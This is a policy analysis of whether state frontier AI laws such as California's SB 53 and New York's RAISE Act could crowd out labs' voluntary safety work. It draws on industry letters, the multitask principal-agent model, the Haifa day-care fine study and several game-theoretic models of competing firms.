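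## How could a legal minimum shrink a lab's other safety work?

A legal minimum may lead a lab to do less safety work, even though the lab is free to exceed it. Only some of its staff understand the risks well, its managers notice some kinds of work more than others, and its lawyers read what it publishes. Opponents of the state bills raised some of these problems while legislators were still drafting them, as did Anthropic, which later endorsed SB 53.

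### What companies and trade groups said

R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a letter that eight trade associations and advocacy groups signed that May, warns that "consumers may ultimately be less protected" if developers spend too much time and money on compliance checklists and on documentation rules that technical progress might make obsolete. The signers worry both that compliance takes people away from safety work and that written rules lock in methods that ought to keep changing.

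One of the signatories, the Business Software Alliance (2025), made similar complaints about SB 53 that August. The alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called the bill "extremely prescriptive" and wrote that the reporting deadlines would force companies "to divert resources from addressing the safety of systems" during an incident.

Anthropic (2024) had raised both worries about SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom later vetoed, in a July letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It asked the state to allow 15 days for incident reports instead of 72 hours, arguing that the shorter deadline was "more likely to distract people trying to respond to a potential incident" than to help. It also objected to a requirement for precise, reproducible test procedures, which it said risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices.

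As evidence, Anthropic said that its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the first product launch under the policy still exposed many ambiguities. This is reasonable evidence that methods were changing quickly in 2024 and that writing a safety plan takes up senior people's time. But in the same letter, Anthropic called the policy a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a $100 million model. A month later, after legislators had amended the bill, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours" and that it would push labs to invest in the science of reducing risk.

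OpenAI did not argue in its letters that a legal minimum would shrink a lab's other safety work. When OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047, it was concerned that state and federal agencies would compete for "scarce talent." In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked California to treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He wanted to avoid duplicate requirements, but he did not say that they would come at the expense of safety.

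None of the letters gives data on safety work that compliance has displaced, and they mostly describe stricter laws than the ones that passed. The trade groups attacked an early text of RAISE. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the legislature later replaced that text's framework requirements with California's. The Business Software Alliance complained that an employee's brief, accidental access to model weights would count as a reportable incident. Under the final SB 53, unauthorized access counts only if it results in death or injury.

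These changes mostly resolve the worry that a law would lock labs into fixed safety methods. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill relied on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The worry that compliance would take staff away from other safety work remains more plausible, because someone has to write the reports however flexible their contents are.

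### Scarce staff and time

Suppose a lab has ten people with the expertise to test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. A lawyer can draft the section of the compliance framework that describes the test, but one of the ten has to check it for accuracy. These experts also have to help summarize the results for the transparency report and answer the auditor's questions. They would otherwise have spent those hours on other tests.

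How much time compliance takes is uncertain. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, warned that the RAISE bill "risks prioritizing compliance over actual safety outcomes". He asked several leading chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours one frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

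These are rough guesses about a bill that still required annual audits. The method's results also vary widely between models. In AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, estimates of the first-year work for a California rule on risk assessments were 400 to 580 hours from Claude and Grok, but 90 to 250 from ChatGPT. The official figure was 120.

Even so, the estimates help show when a shortage would matter. Ten full-time experts work about 20,000 hours a year. If they did all the compliance work, it would take between 5% and 14% of their time in the first year. If a hundred people shared the work, it would take about 1% of their time.

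The law reduces safety work in this way only if the same people do both compliance and safety work, the lab can't quickly replace them, and the hours spent on compliance come out of safety work. The trade groups warned in their letter of resources moving "from research and development toward compliance activities", but much of a lab's research and development makes its models more capable. If a lab frees up resources for compliance by delaying a product feature, the law hasn't displaced any safety work.

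Reporting deadlines can also take staff away from safety work when they are most needed. A transparency report is due at release, when the testers are busiest, and engineers may have to write an incident report while they are still trying to contain the incident. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is the one Anthropic asked for in 2024, although the Business Software Alliance considered even that unreasonable. New York and Illinois chose 72 hours, which Anthropic had called a distraction.

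If compliance work takes researchers away from voluntary safety work, a lab should do less voluntary work around filing dates and major releases. Its time records would show researchers moving to compliance tasks, and the studies they usually publish would come out late. The effect should be strongest in the first year, before new staff arrive and while the lab is writing its compliance documents from scratch.

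The best reply is that large labs can hire more people and that the new duties are small relative to their budgets. At an invented rate of $500 an hour, even 2,810 hours would cost about $1.4 million, or less than 0.3% of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer. The bills' sponsors also argued that labs were already doing much of the work. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", and Rinehart quotes Assemblymember Alex Bores, the sponsor of RAISE, saying that his bill would "not require many changes" from most AI companies. Later state laws add even less work. RAISE, for example, "harmonizes directly with existing rules", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

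AI may also take over some of the work of complying with a rule. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to run evaluations, compile transparency reports and watch for incidents. They suggest that lawmakers could delay a rule until AI can do most of that work. Some tasks will be harder to automate. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* gives the example of human red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

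Compliance costs can also grow well beyond early estimates. O'Keefe and Frazier cite one estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks of all kinds. They also quote a 2015 article in which HSBC put its yearly spending on financial-crime compliance at $750 million to $800 million, or a quarter of the operating budget for its US business. Complying with the current state AI safety laws costs far less than that.

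The reply is also more convincing about money than about staff, because a lab can hire another lawyer much faster than it can find someone able to judge the quality of a bioweapons test. The leading labs would probably lose little safety work, and only temporarily. A developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue and has only a few safety staff could lose much more.

### When audited work pushes out unaudited work

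A lab with plenty of staff could still shift its attention towards the work that outsiders check. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard model of this problem. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but capture little of pupils' curiosity or creative thinking. Critics feared that teachers who earned bonuses for test scores would spend less time on everything else.

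In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, *t*₁ and *t*₂, at a personal cost *C*. The employer can measure only the first task, and imperfectly, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. The worker adds effort to each task until the cost of one more unit equals the reward for it, which is α for the measured task and zero for the other.

Now suppose that how tiring the work is depends only on total effort, *t*₁ + *t*₂, so an hour on either task is equally tiring. Any bonus for the measured task then makes it the better use of every hour, so the worker stops doing the unmeasured one. If the employer needs both tasks done, it does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if it can measure the first task perfectly.

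A fixed wage works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because they assume that a worker may enjoy working up to a point, even without a bonus, and will divide that effort among tasks as the employer asks. A lab likewise does voluntary safety work for reasons other than a legal penalty. Attaching a penalty to some of its safety work could draw effort away from the rest.

A less extreme version shows how partial displacement can happen. In this invented example, a lab does *a* units of audited work, such as running the tests named in its framework, and *u* units of unaudited work, such as looking for dangerous behaviour that nobody has yet written a test for. Its total cost is:

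½*a*² + ½*u*² + *kau*

The number *k* describes how far the two tasks compete. If *k* is positive, doing more of one makes the other more expensive, perhaps because both need the same people. Without a law, the lab gains 60 from each unit of either task, through fewer accidents, a better reputation and happier staff. It keeps adding work until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives two equations:

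*a* + *ku* = 60

*u* + *ka* = 60

With *k* at 0.5, the lab does 40 units of each. An audit then makes each audited unit worth an extra 15, because each one lowers the risk of a penalty. The first equation becomes *a* + 0.5*u* = 75, the second stays the same, and the lab changes its plans as follows.

| | Audited work | Unaudited work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 40 | 40 | 80 |
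| After the audit | 60 | 30 | 90 |

The audit adds 20 units of audited work and leads the lab to cut 10 units of other work, so the displacement rate is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. Total effort rises, but the public may be less protected. If each unaudited unit prevents three times as much harm as an audited one, protection falls from 40 + 3 × 40 = 160 to 60 + 3 × 30 = 150. With these changes in effort, protection falls whenever an unaudited unit prevents more than twice as much harm as an audited one.

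As long as the lab still does some of both tasks, the displacement rate in this example equals *k*. If the tasks don't compete, *k* is 0 and the audit displaces no unaudited work. If *k* is negative, each task makes the other easier, and the audit leads the lab to do more unaudited work. This could happen if a lab built better testing software for its auditor and its researchers then used it to look for new problems. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly argue that if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the case for rewarding test scores gets stronger.

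The bonus in the model rewards every extra unit of measured work, whereas the state acts impose a duty that a lab can finish. Once a lab has followed its framework and published its reports, it has no legal reason to move more people from other work to compliance. Suppose a lab splits 60 hours of safety work equally between audited and unaudited tasks. If the law required 45 hours of audited work, the 15 extra hours would all come from voluntary unaudited work, but 15 hours of that work would remain. A lab could still recreate the bonus internally by promoting managers for clean audits and ignoring everything else they do.

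For this mechanism to matter, the law must make some safety work more visible than other work, the two kinds of work must compete for staff or attention, and the consequences must be serious enough to change the lab's plans. Its effect should therefore grow when Illinois's audits begin in 2028. If it is operating, the lab should do more work on topics named in the framework and less on open-ended research or risks outside the legal definition of catastrophe, even if its total safety staff stays the same. A staff shortage alone would produce that pattern less reliably, and the shortage should ease as the lab hires.

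The best reply to this argument also comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom, who find that an employer should give the most easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A lab can do this by having a compliance team handle audits while researchers keep their own goals and managers. Researchers then have little reason to neglect work that the auditor never sees, although the two teams still compete for money and computing power.

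Whether a legal minimum shrinks a lab's other safety work also depends heavily on what auditors examine. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that poorly implemented audits could "not focus on the core safety aspects of the bill", but said that well-implemented ones could produce well-defined standards and a working audit industry. An auditor who asks how a lab looks for unknown risks would reveal some of its unmeasured safety work.

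### Can a legal duty weaken a sense of responsibility?

Some voluntary safety work depends on people feeling responsible for it. A researcher may run an extra test over a weekend because nobody else will. If the law makes safety the compliance team's job, the researcher may decide the team's tests are enough. An executive could likewise treat compliance as proof that the company has done its part.

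The best-known evidence for an effect like this comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied parents who collected their children after the four o'clock closing time, which forced a teacher to stay late. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks in early 1998, then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and left the other four unchanged.

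The fine was 10 shekels, about $2.70 at the time, for each child whose parent came ten or more minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of the seventeenth week, the centres removed the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting late arrivals for another four weeks. The table gives the average number per centre per week, calculated from the study's figures for each centre.

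| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, with the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled where there was a fine and stayed high after it ended. They hardly changed elsewhere. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine works this way, and they say it is easy to imagine a very large one stopping lateness altogether.

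The later paper *Is a Fine Still a Price?* summarizes a common explanation, that the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy and so weakened their sense of obligation to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini put more emphasis on what parents inferred from the fine. The original contract did not say what would happen to parents who were often late, so a parent might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. The fine gave parents reason to believe that paying 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and removing the fine gave them no new reason to worry.

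The information argument applies more easily to companies because it doesn't assume that they have moral motives. Before 2026, a lab that ignored its own safety policy could not know how legislators would react. SB 53 capped the state's penalty at a sum that is small for a leading lab. A lab that had behaved well for fear of a harsher response might now become less careful. But California's legislators are already considering stricter bills, so labs have little reason to think the law will stay this lenient. Labs also still risk bad publicity and private lawsuits, whatever the state does.

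Other differences also weaken the comparison. The parents were paying for extra time with a teacher and knew the centre would notice if they were late, whereas a lab that departs from its framework is breaking the law and may hope nobody finds out. The study also measured lateness, which the centres fined, so its closest equivalent would be labs breaking their frameworks more often. The main worry about labs is that they would cut work the law doesn't cover, and the study does not show that parents became less considerate in other ways.

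The conscience argument fits individual employees better than companies. It assumes that employees do some safety work out of duty and see the legal minimum as all they owe, and that managers don't make up the difference. If it is right, voluntary work should fall even at labs where compliance takes few hours and staff are plentiful. Employees would also respond more often to requests for extra tests by saying the law doesn't require them. The day-care result suggests that this attitude could persist after a repeal of SB 53, so voluntary work might not recover. But four weeks of data on parents is weak evidence for a prediction about companies.

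The best reply is that a law can also strengthen a sense of duty. A safety researcher who once had only an opinion can now point to a legal commitment, and has some protection when reporting a breach. An article on SB 53 from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the lawyer Lily Li as saying that the whistleblower rules could create change within companies, because employees can complain to regulators. Labs also have reasons besides conscience to do most of their safety work, since unpredictable AI products are hard to sell.

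In the multitask model, a bigger penalty for neglecting audited work draws more effort away from everything else. In the day-care study, however, the trouble may have been that the fine was too small for anyone to fear. Raising SB 53's maximum penalty could therefore make labs take their frameworks more seriously but also make them neglect unaudited work.

### Would a careful lawyer advise promising less?

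Legal exposure could change what a lab publishes before it changes any test. A lab can be penalized for breaking a promise in its compliance framework, so a lawyer reviewing the draft will want to soften any promise the lab might not keep.

Suppose a lab has 20 model releases a year to test for a particular risk and misses one because of a scheduling mistake. The mistake may cost the lab up to $1 million if its framework says it "will" run the test before every release, but probably breaks no rule if the framework says it "generally" does. The lab's lawyer therefore recommends "generally", although the lab runs 19 tests under either wording.

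That lab now promises less but does as much safety work as before, so the displacement rate is zero. The public has still lost an assurance it could have held the lab to.

Law firms' advice on SB 53 suggests that the pressure comes partly from liability for what labs publish. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) says that misleading statements may now bring civil liability, and that developers' legal teams will have to decide which parts of internal protocols and test results they can safely withhold. It also warns against redacting too much. Wharton's *SB 53* says that legal, intellectual-property and public-affairs staff will have to coordinate carefully to publish the documents. According to Li, consumers could also use the required disclosures as evidence in lawsuits over unfair or deceptive business practices, so the state's penalty may not be the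 largest cost a lawyer worries about.

A lab that weakens its public safety promises can end up doing less safety work. A safety team can cite a firm promise when an executive wants to skip a test before a launch. If the lab has promised only to "generally" run the test, the executive can easily answer that this launch is an exception.

Fear of creating evidence could harm safety work more directly. A court might order a lab to hand over the internal details behind its published risk summaries. A lab that expects an alarming result might therefore choose a narrower test or not run the test at all. Staff might also discuss problems in meetings instead of writing them down, which would make the problems harder for colleagues to fix. In these cases the law reduces actual safety work, so the displacement rate rises above zero.

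Lawyers will have this effect only if the lab sees a real chance of a lawsuit or penalty and vague wording is safer than a precise promise. The second condition holds more clearly in California than in New York, which demands more detail. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces the legal risk from an honest mistake about a model's dangers, but it does much less to protect a lab that promised a specific test and failed to run it.

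A reader cannot tell from a lab's framework alone whether the lab is only promising less or also doing less. A lab that was only promising less would weaken the framework's wording, perhaps by changing "will" to "may" or removing fixed deadlines, but it would run the same tests and report as many results in its system cards as before. If it was also doing less, its system cards would cover fewer risks, outside evaluators would get less access, and internal records would show tests that staff had proposed and lawyers had stopped.

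The best reply is that a law can also make weak promises risky. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic praised SB 1047 for tying a developer's liability for harm to the quality of its safety plan. Under that bill, a lawyer who removed a useful safeguard from the plan might have protected the lab from one lawsuit but exposed it to a larger one. SB 53 has no such link, although a court could still hold a lab liable for careless work under ordinary negligence law.

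In the same letter, Anthropic suggested that lawmakers back up transparency rules with stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators who have a reason to prevent catastrophes, or insurance rules. Any of these would give the lab's lawyer a reason to ask whether the plan was good enough, as well as whether the lab could follow it.

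## What do formal models of competing firms predict?

The multitask model covers the choices of a single lab. But how much safety work a lab does also depends on its customers, its rivals and the people campaigning for stricter laws, and a new law can change what all of them do. Economists model these interactions as games. They specify the players, the order in which they move and what each gains, then work out what each would do if it could foresee the others' responses.

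Four models of competing firms, three about AI and one about pollution, help predict how a legal minimum affects voluntary safety work. In all four, a regulator can measure safety, whereas the state acts mostly require a lab to publish its own plan and follow it. The models therefore fit a future law with a measurable safety standard better than SB 53.

### When a company can leave safety to its customer

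Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies that build a product together. A general developer, such as an AI lab, makes a model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the general developer, the specialist or both.
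2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The general developer invests in safety.
4. The specialist adds as much further safety as it likes, and the product goes on sale.

If either company withdraws, both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much.

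Call the general developer's investment *x* and the safety of the finished product *y*. If the companies split the revenue equally, and all the other numbers in the model are set to 1, their profits are:

General developer: ½*y* − *x*²

Specialist: ½*y* − (*y* − *x*)²

Without a law, the specialist adds safety until any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. It stops at 0.25, however much the general developer has added. So if the general developer adds 0.1 less, the finished product is 0.1 less safe and both companies lose revenue. The general developer's best choice is also to add 0.25, which brings the product's safety to 0.50.

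Now suppose the law requires the specialist to bring the product's safety up to 0.49, although the product is already safer than that. The general developer can then invest nothing, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The general developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the specialist barely breaks even, and safety falls to 0.49. The table shows results for other required levels, using the formulas from Laufer and colleagues and the same equal split.

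| Minimum for the specialist | General developer invests | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

A legal minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the general developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe. A minimum above 0.50 makes it safer, although the general developer still does less than before. The general developer has to contribute something, because the specialist could not afford to reach 0.60 alone.

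At a minimum of 0.49, the law makes the specialist do 0.24 more safety work and the general developer does 0.25 less, a displacement rate of about 1.04. The two companies' combined safety spending still rises from 0.125 to 0.24, because it costs more for one company to do all the work than for two to share it. Anyone who measured safety work in dollars would therefore conclude that the law had nearly doubled it.

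The result does not depend on an equal split of revenue. In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, the companies renegotiate after the regulator announces the minimum. The general developer takes about 88% of the revenue and still invests 0.245, but final safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49. They also prove that, as long as both companies get some of the revenue, some minimum below the unregulated level always lowers safety.

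The state frontier laws put their heavier duties on the other company, the general developer that trains the model. A small specialist that adapts the model for hospitals has none of these duties. In the example, a minimum of 0.20 for the general developer alone would change nothing, because it already invests 0.25. A minimum of 0.30 would raise final safety to 0.55. The law would be fully additive, because the specialist would still add its usual 0.25. The general developer would give up on the product only if the minimum were above about 0.68.

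Labs also sell their own products, such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company that both trains the model and sells the finished product has no specialist to leave the safety work to, so the backfiring result is a poor argument against SB 53. It is a better argument against Congress overriding state laws on frontier models and leaving only weak rules on how hospitals or banks use AI.

Laufer and colleagues also find that minimum safety levels for both companies can leave both better off. If the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.50 and the specialist must raise the product to 1, each earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Without a law, each company pays for all its own safety work but gets only half the revenue from it, so both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. A law makes the promise reliable, which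 may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

### When customers top up a lab's work

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies a similar supply chain but gets a different result. One provider sells access to a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety training, then negotiates a fee with each business. Each business then decides whether to do more safety training of its own, and the businesses compete for buyers.

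If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. The provider still has a reason to invest, because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

Each business compares the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them. Suppose that doubling the safety work halves the cost of accidents. If the provider has contributed *p* units and the business adds *k* units at a cost of 1 each, its total cost is:

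10,000 ÷ (*k* + *p*) + *k*

This cost is lowest when total safety, *k* + *p*, is 100, so the business makes up any shortfall in the provider's contribution. If the provider contributes 40, the business adds 60, and if the provider contributes 100 or more, the business adds nothing. Tsoy calls this target *k*ₘ, and it rises with the cost of accidents and falls with the cost of safety work.

**Proposition 6.1** covers a law that sets a minimum for the finished product. If the minimum is at or below *k*ₘ, nobody changes anything. If it is higher, each business adds whatever is needed to reach it, and the provider invests at least as much as before. In the example, a minimum of 80 has no effect, while a minimum of 130 makes the business add 90 instead of 60 if the provider stays at 40.

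**Proposition 6.2** covers a law that sets a minimum investment for the provider. The provider invests the larger of the required amount and the amount it would have chosen anyway. Each business still tops up the total to *k*ₘ. The table shows the results for the example.

| Minimum for the provider | Provider contributes | Each business adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
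| 70 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

With a minimum of 70, the law requires 30 units of new work and each business cuts 30, so the displacement rate for each product is 1. With a minimum of 120, the law requires 80 units of new work and each business cuts 60, so the rate is 0.75. Total safety rises only when the provider has to do more than the businesses originally wanted.

This replacement may be harmless or even useful, because the provider's work improves every business's product instead of just one. If ten travel agencies each drop 30 units of work that the provider now does for all of them, the industry has removed a lot of duplication and no chatbot is less safe. Tsoy finds that providers may invest less than would be best for the industry, because they collect only part of the benefit in fees. A moderate minimum can then raise total profits.

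A very high minimum can drive the provider out of the market. No business will pay more for a model than it gains from using it, so there is a limit to what the provider can earn in fees, but there is no limit to how much safety work a law could require. With subscription fees, the provider's profit is:

*m* × φ × *S* − *C*

*m* is the number of businesses, *S* is what each gains from using the model, φ is the share of that gain the provider can negotiate, and *C* is the provider's safety spending. Suppose ten businesses each gain $8 million and the provider gets half. It earns $40 million after running costs, so a law requiring $45 million of safety work would make it leave the market. A very strict safety minimum for the finished product could have a similar effect by making the businesses stop using the model.

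Tsoy finds no case in which a weak minimum lowers safety, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The results also depend on how the last company behaves without a law. In Tsoy's model, businesses already make up for anything the provider leaves undone, so a weak minimum gives the provider no new reason to cut back. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds a fixed amount of safety until a law forces it to fill the gap.

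The state acts bind the provider, so Proposition 6.2 applies. But Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk and covers smaller errors, such as toxic language or bad advice, that more training data can reduce. A travel agency loses business if its chatbot insults people, but it would bear almost none of the harm if someone used the same model to help make a biological weapon. The agency's target for risks like that is probably close to zero, so a law would have almost no downstream work to replace. By the same reasoning, a minimum that made a lab do more about catastrophic risk would be almost fully additive.

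It would have to be a real minimum, though. Tsoy assumes that regulators can check the amount of safety work perfectly, but SB 53 does not set an amount. The present acts also seem unlikely to drive labs out of the market, because they cost so little to comply with.

Tsoy's model offers little insight into competition between labs. An appendix suggests that adding more providers would mainly lower their fees and leave safety investment unchanged. This result is hard to reconcile with labs' statements that they fear falling behind, so a model of a race is more useful for studying competition.

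### When developers race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers racing for a large prize. Each developer either takes safety precautions throughout or cuts corners. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down. A developer that cuts corners moves *s* times as fast as one that takes precautions, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

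When the prize is large, the smaller costs and benefits before anyone wins it hardly matter. Suppose cutting corners on safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and carries a 50% risk of disaster. If two careful developers can each expect to earn 1, the payoffs are roughly as follows.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 1 | 0 |
| **Developer cuts corners** | 1.5 | 0.75 |

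Each developer would earn 1 if both were careful, but only 0.75 if both cut corners. Yet each earns more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a law that made both careful would help them both.

The outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Two developers that both cut corners earn (1 − risk) × *s* each, which is more than two careful ones earn if the risk is below 1 − 1/*s*, or 33% in this example. If the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%, developers settle on being careful without any law, because disaster is so likely. Between 33% and 78%, they cut corners even though they would all do better if they were all careful.

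Suppose a regulator now slows down every developer that cuts corners. If the penalty is large enough, developers become careful in the middle range, where the law is needed. But they also become careful below 33%, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation because they consider the shortcuts worthwhile there. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only dangerous shortcuts, but the risk of a new technology often becomes clear only after people have adopted it widely.

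Their alternative is to let each developer choose, before the race, whether to promise to be careful. The promise binds only if both agree, and a developer that breaks it is punished. If either declines, both are free to cut corners.

At a 50% risk, a developer that declines to commit therefore earns 0.75 against any rival that responds in this way. A developer that offers to commit earns 1 if its rival also commits and 0.75 if not, so offering is better. At a 10% risk, two developers that cut corners earn 1.35 each, so declining is better. So developers commit when careful development earns both of them more, and the regulator does not need to know the risk.

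The system still needs a credible penalty. At a 50% risk, a developer that promised to be careful and then cheated could earn a payoff of 1.5 if nobody punished it. Han and colleagues find that some cheats survive when rivals must punish them and doing so slows the rivals as much as the cheat. Punishment by an outside institution gives similar results to effective punishment by rivals.

Over-regulation in this model means that the law makes developers do extra safety work, some of which is not worth the delay. This is the opposite of displacement. The judgement of what is worthwhile counts only the developers' own gains and losses. Cutting corners is still worthwhile by this measure at a 30% risk of disaster, because 0.7 × 1.5 is slightly more than 1. But most victims of the catastrophes that the state acts cover would have no stake in the race. If the model included their losses, far fewer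 shortcuts would count as worthwhile.

SB 53 mixes the two systems. A large frontier developer has to publish a framework but chooses most of the promises in it. Unlike the promises in the model, these can be very weak, and they do not lapse if a rival refuses to make similar ones. Anthropic's rival-dependent commitments are closer to the model in that respect, although no rival has to agree to them.

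The penalties also differ. In the formal model, a firm that cheats loses speed and may lose the race. A $1 million fine would not slow a leading lab. An order to delay a release or stop using an AI model would be much closer to the formal model's penalty, and the emergency orders in California's proposed AB 1 might be too.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to the race. These regulators decide whether to pay for good testing tools and staff, and developers see that decision before choosing how careful to be. Some developers are careful only if the regulator is likely to catch them being careless, so a law on its own does not change what they do.

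Bova and colleagues also warn against paying regulators only when they catch a violation. A regulator that deters violations would then earn less, so it would have little reason to keep deterring them. They would instead pay regulators routinely and withhold payment from those that miss something they should have found. Illinois's ban on result-based audit fees rules out bounties for catching violations, but an auditor that overlooks problems may still collect its full fee.

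### Voluntary work meant to prevent a law

Companies sometimes regulate themselves so that legislators will leave them alone. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a game between an industry and the public. The companies first decide how much to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. If it campaigns, the political process determines what the companies must do.

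The key assumption is that campaigning for a law takes time and money. The public will not campaign for a law that would improve things only slightly, so companies can prevent one by voluntarily doing part of what it would require. This makes campaigning less rewarding, much as a company's low prices can make it less rewarding for a competitor to enter its market.

In an invented example, a strict law would require 50 units of safety work, each worth 1 to the public, and campaigning for the law would take effort the public values at 20. If the companies do nothing, the public campaigns because the law would add 50 units. If the companies voluntarily do 30 units, the law would add only 20, which is not worth more than the effort of campaigning, so the public doesn't campaign. The companies then avoid the law and do 20 fewer units of work than it would have required.

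Suppose legislators pass a weak law anyway, requiring only 10 units. If everyone then expects no stricter law to follow, the companies have no reason to do the other 20, and total safety work falls from 30 to 10. The displacement rate can't measure this loss because the law compelled no new work. This is the clearest way a weak law could do harm, and it could happen without a staff shortage or a change in anyone's sense of moral obligation.

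But the public can campaign again. If the strict law is still possible and a campaign for it still costs 20, the weak law changes nothing, and the companies have to keep doing 30 units to prevent the strict law. If the weak law lowers the cost of the next campaign to 5, the companies have to do 45 units, which would be crowding in. If it raises the cost to 40, they can safely drop to 10.

A state AI safety law could make stricter rules more or less likely later. SB 53 gives campaigners published frameworks to criticise and definitions that a later bill can amend, and New York's new office can write rules without another act. But a weak law may satisfy people who would otherwise push for a stricter one. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek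 strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. People might react to a modest law in the same way, though the experiments tested voluntary programmes.

Maxwell and colleagues also offer some evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation. They measured that threat by membership of conservation groups, and found that a rise in membership led companies to release fewer toxic chemicals. The measure is imperfect because conservation groups can also organise boycotts and bad publicity, which might make companies clean up even if no law were likely.

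In California, AB 1 and SB 27 still pose that threat. A lab that doesn't want AB 1's state-assigned evaluators in its offices has a reason to invite independent ones now, but it also has cheaper options, such as lobbying. And every lab benefits if the bills fail, even one that did nothing to improve its safety record, so each may hope that the others will make the improvements.

If labs do voluntary safety work mainly to prevent stricter laws, they should do more of it when a bill is gaining support and less when the bill fails. A federal ban on state AI laws would then be especially damaging to safety, because it would remove both the existing legal minimum and the threat of a higher one.

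### Voluntary work meant to impress people

A lab may also do safety work to show that it is more careful than its rivals. Customers and job applicants cannot easily see how careful a lab is, so they look for what economists call signals, which are actions that a careless lab would find too burdensome to copy. In 2023, publishing a detailed safety policy set a lab apart. Now that the law requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework, customers and applicants can learn much less about a lab from whether it has one.

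An invented example shows how a careful lab might respond. Each unit of visible safety work costs the careful lab 1 and a careless lab 2, because the careless lab has to build its testing from scratch. A reputation for being careful is worth 30 to either lab. The careful lab does 15 units to stand out, because matching that would cost the careless lab 30, the full value of the reputation. The careless lab does none, because a smaller effort would not convince anyone that it is careful.

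A law then requires both labs to do 10 units, so only work beyond 10 can distinguish the careless lab from the other. What the labs do next depends on how much people still care and whether there is more work to show them.

| Situation | Careful lab | Careless lab | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 15 | 0 | |
| Law, and a reputation is still worth 30 | 25 | 10 | −1 |
| Law, and a reputation is now worth only 6 | 13 | 10 | 0.2 |
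| Law, and no visible work beyond 10 units is possible | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |

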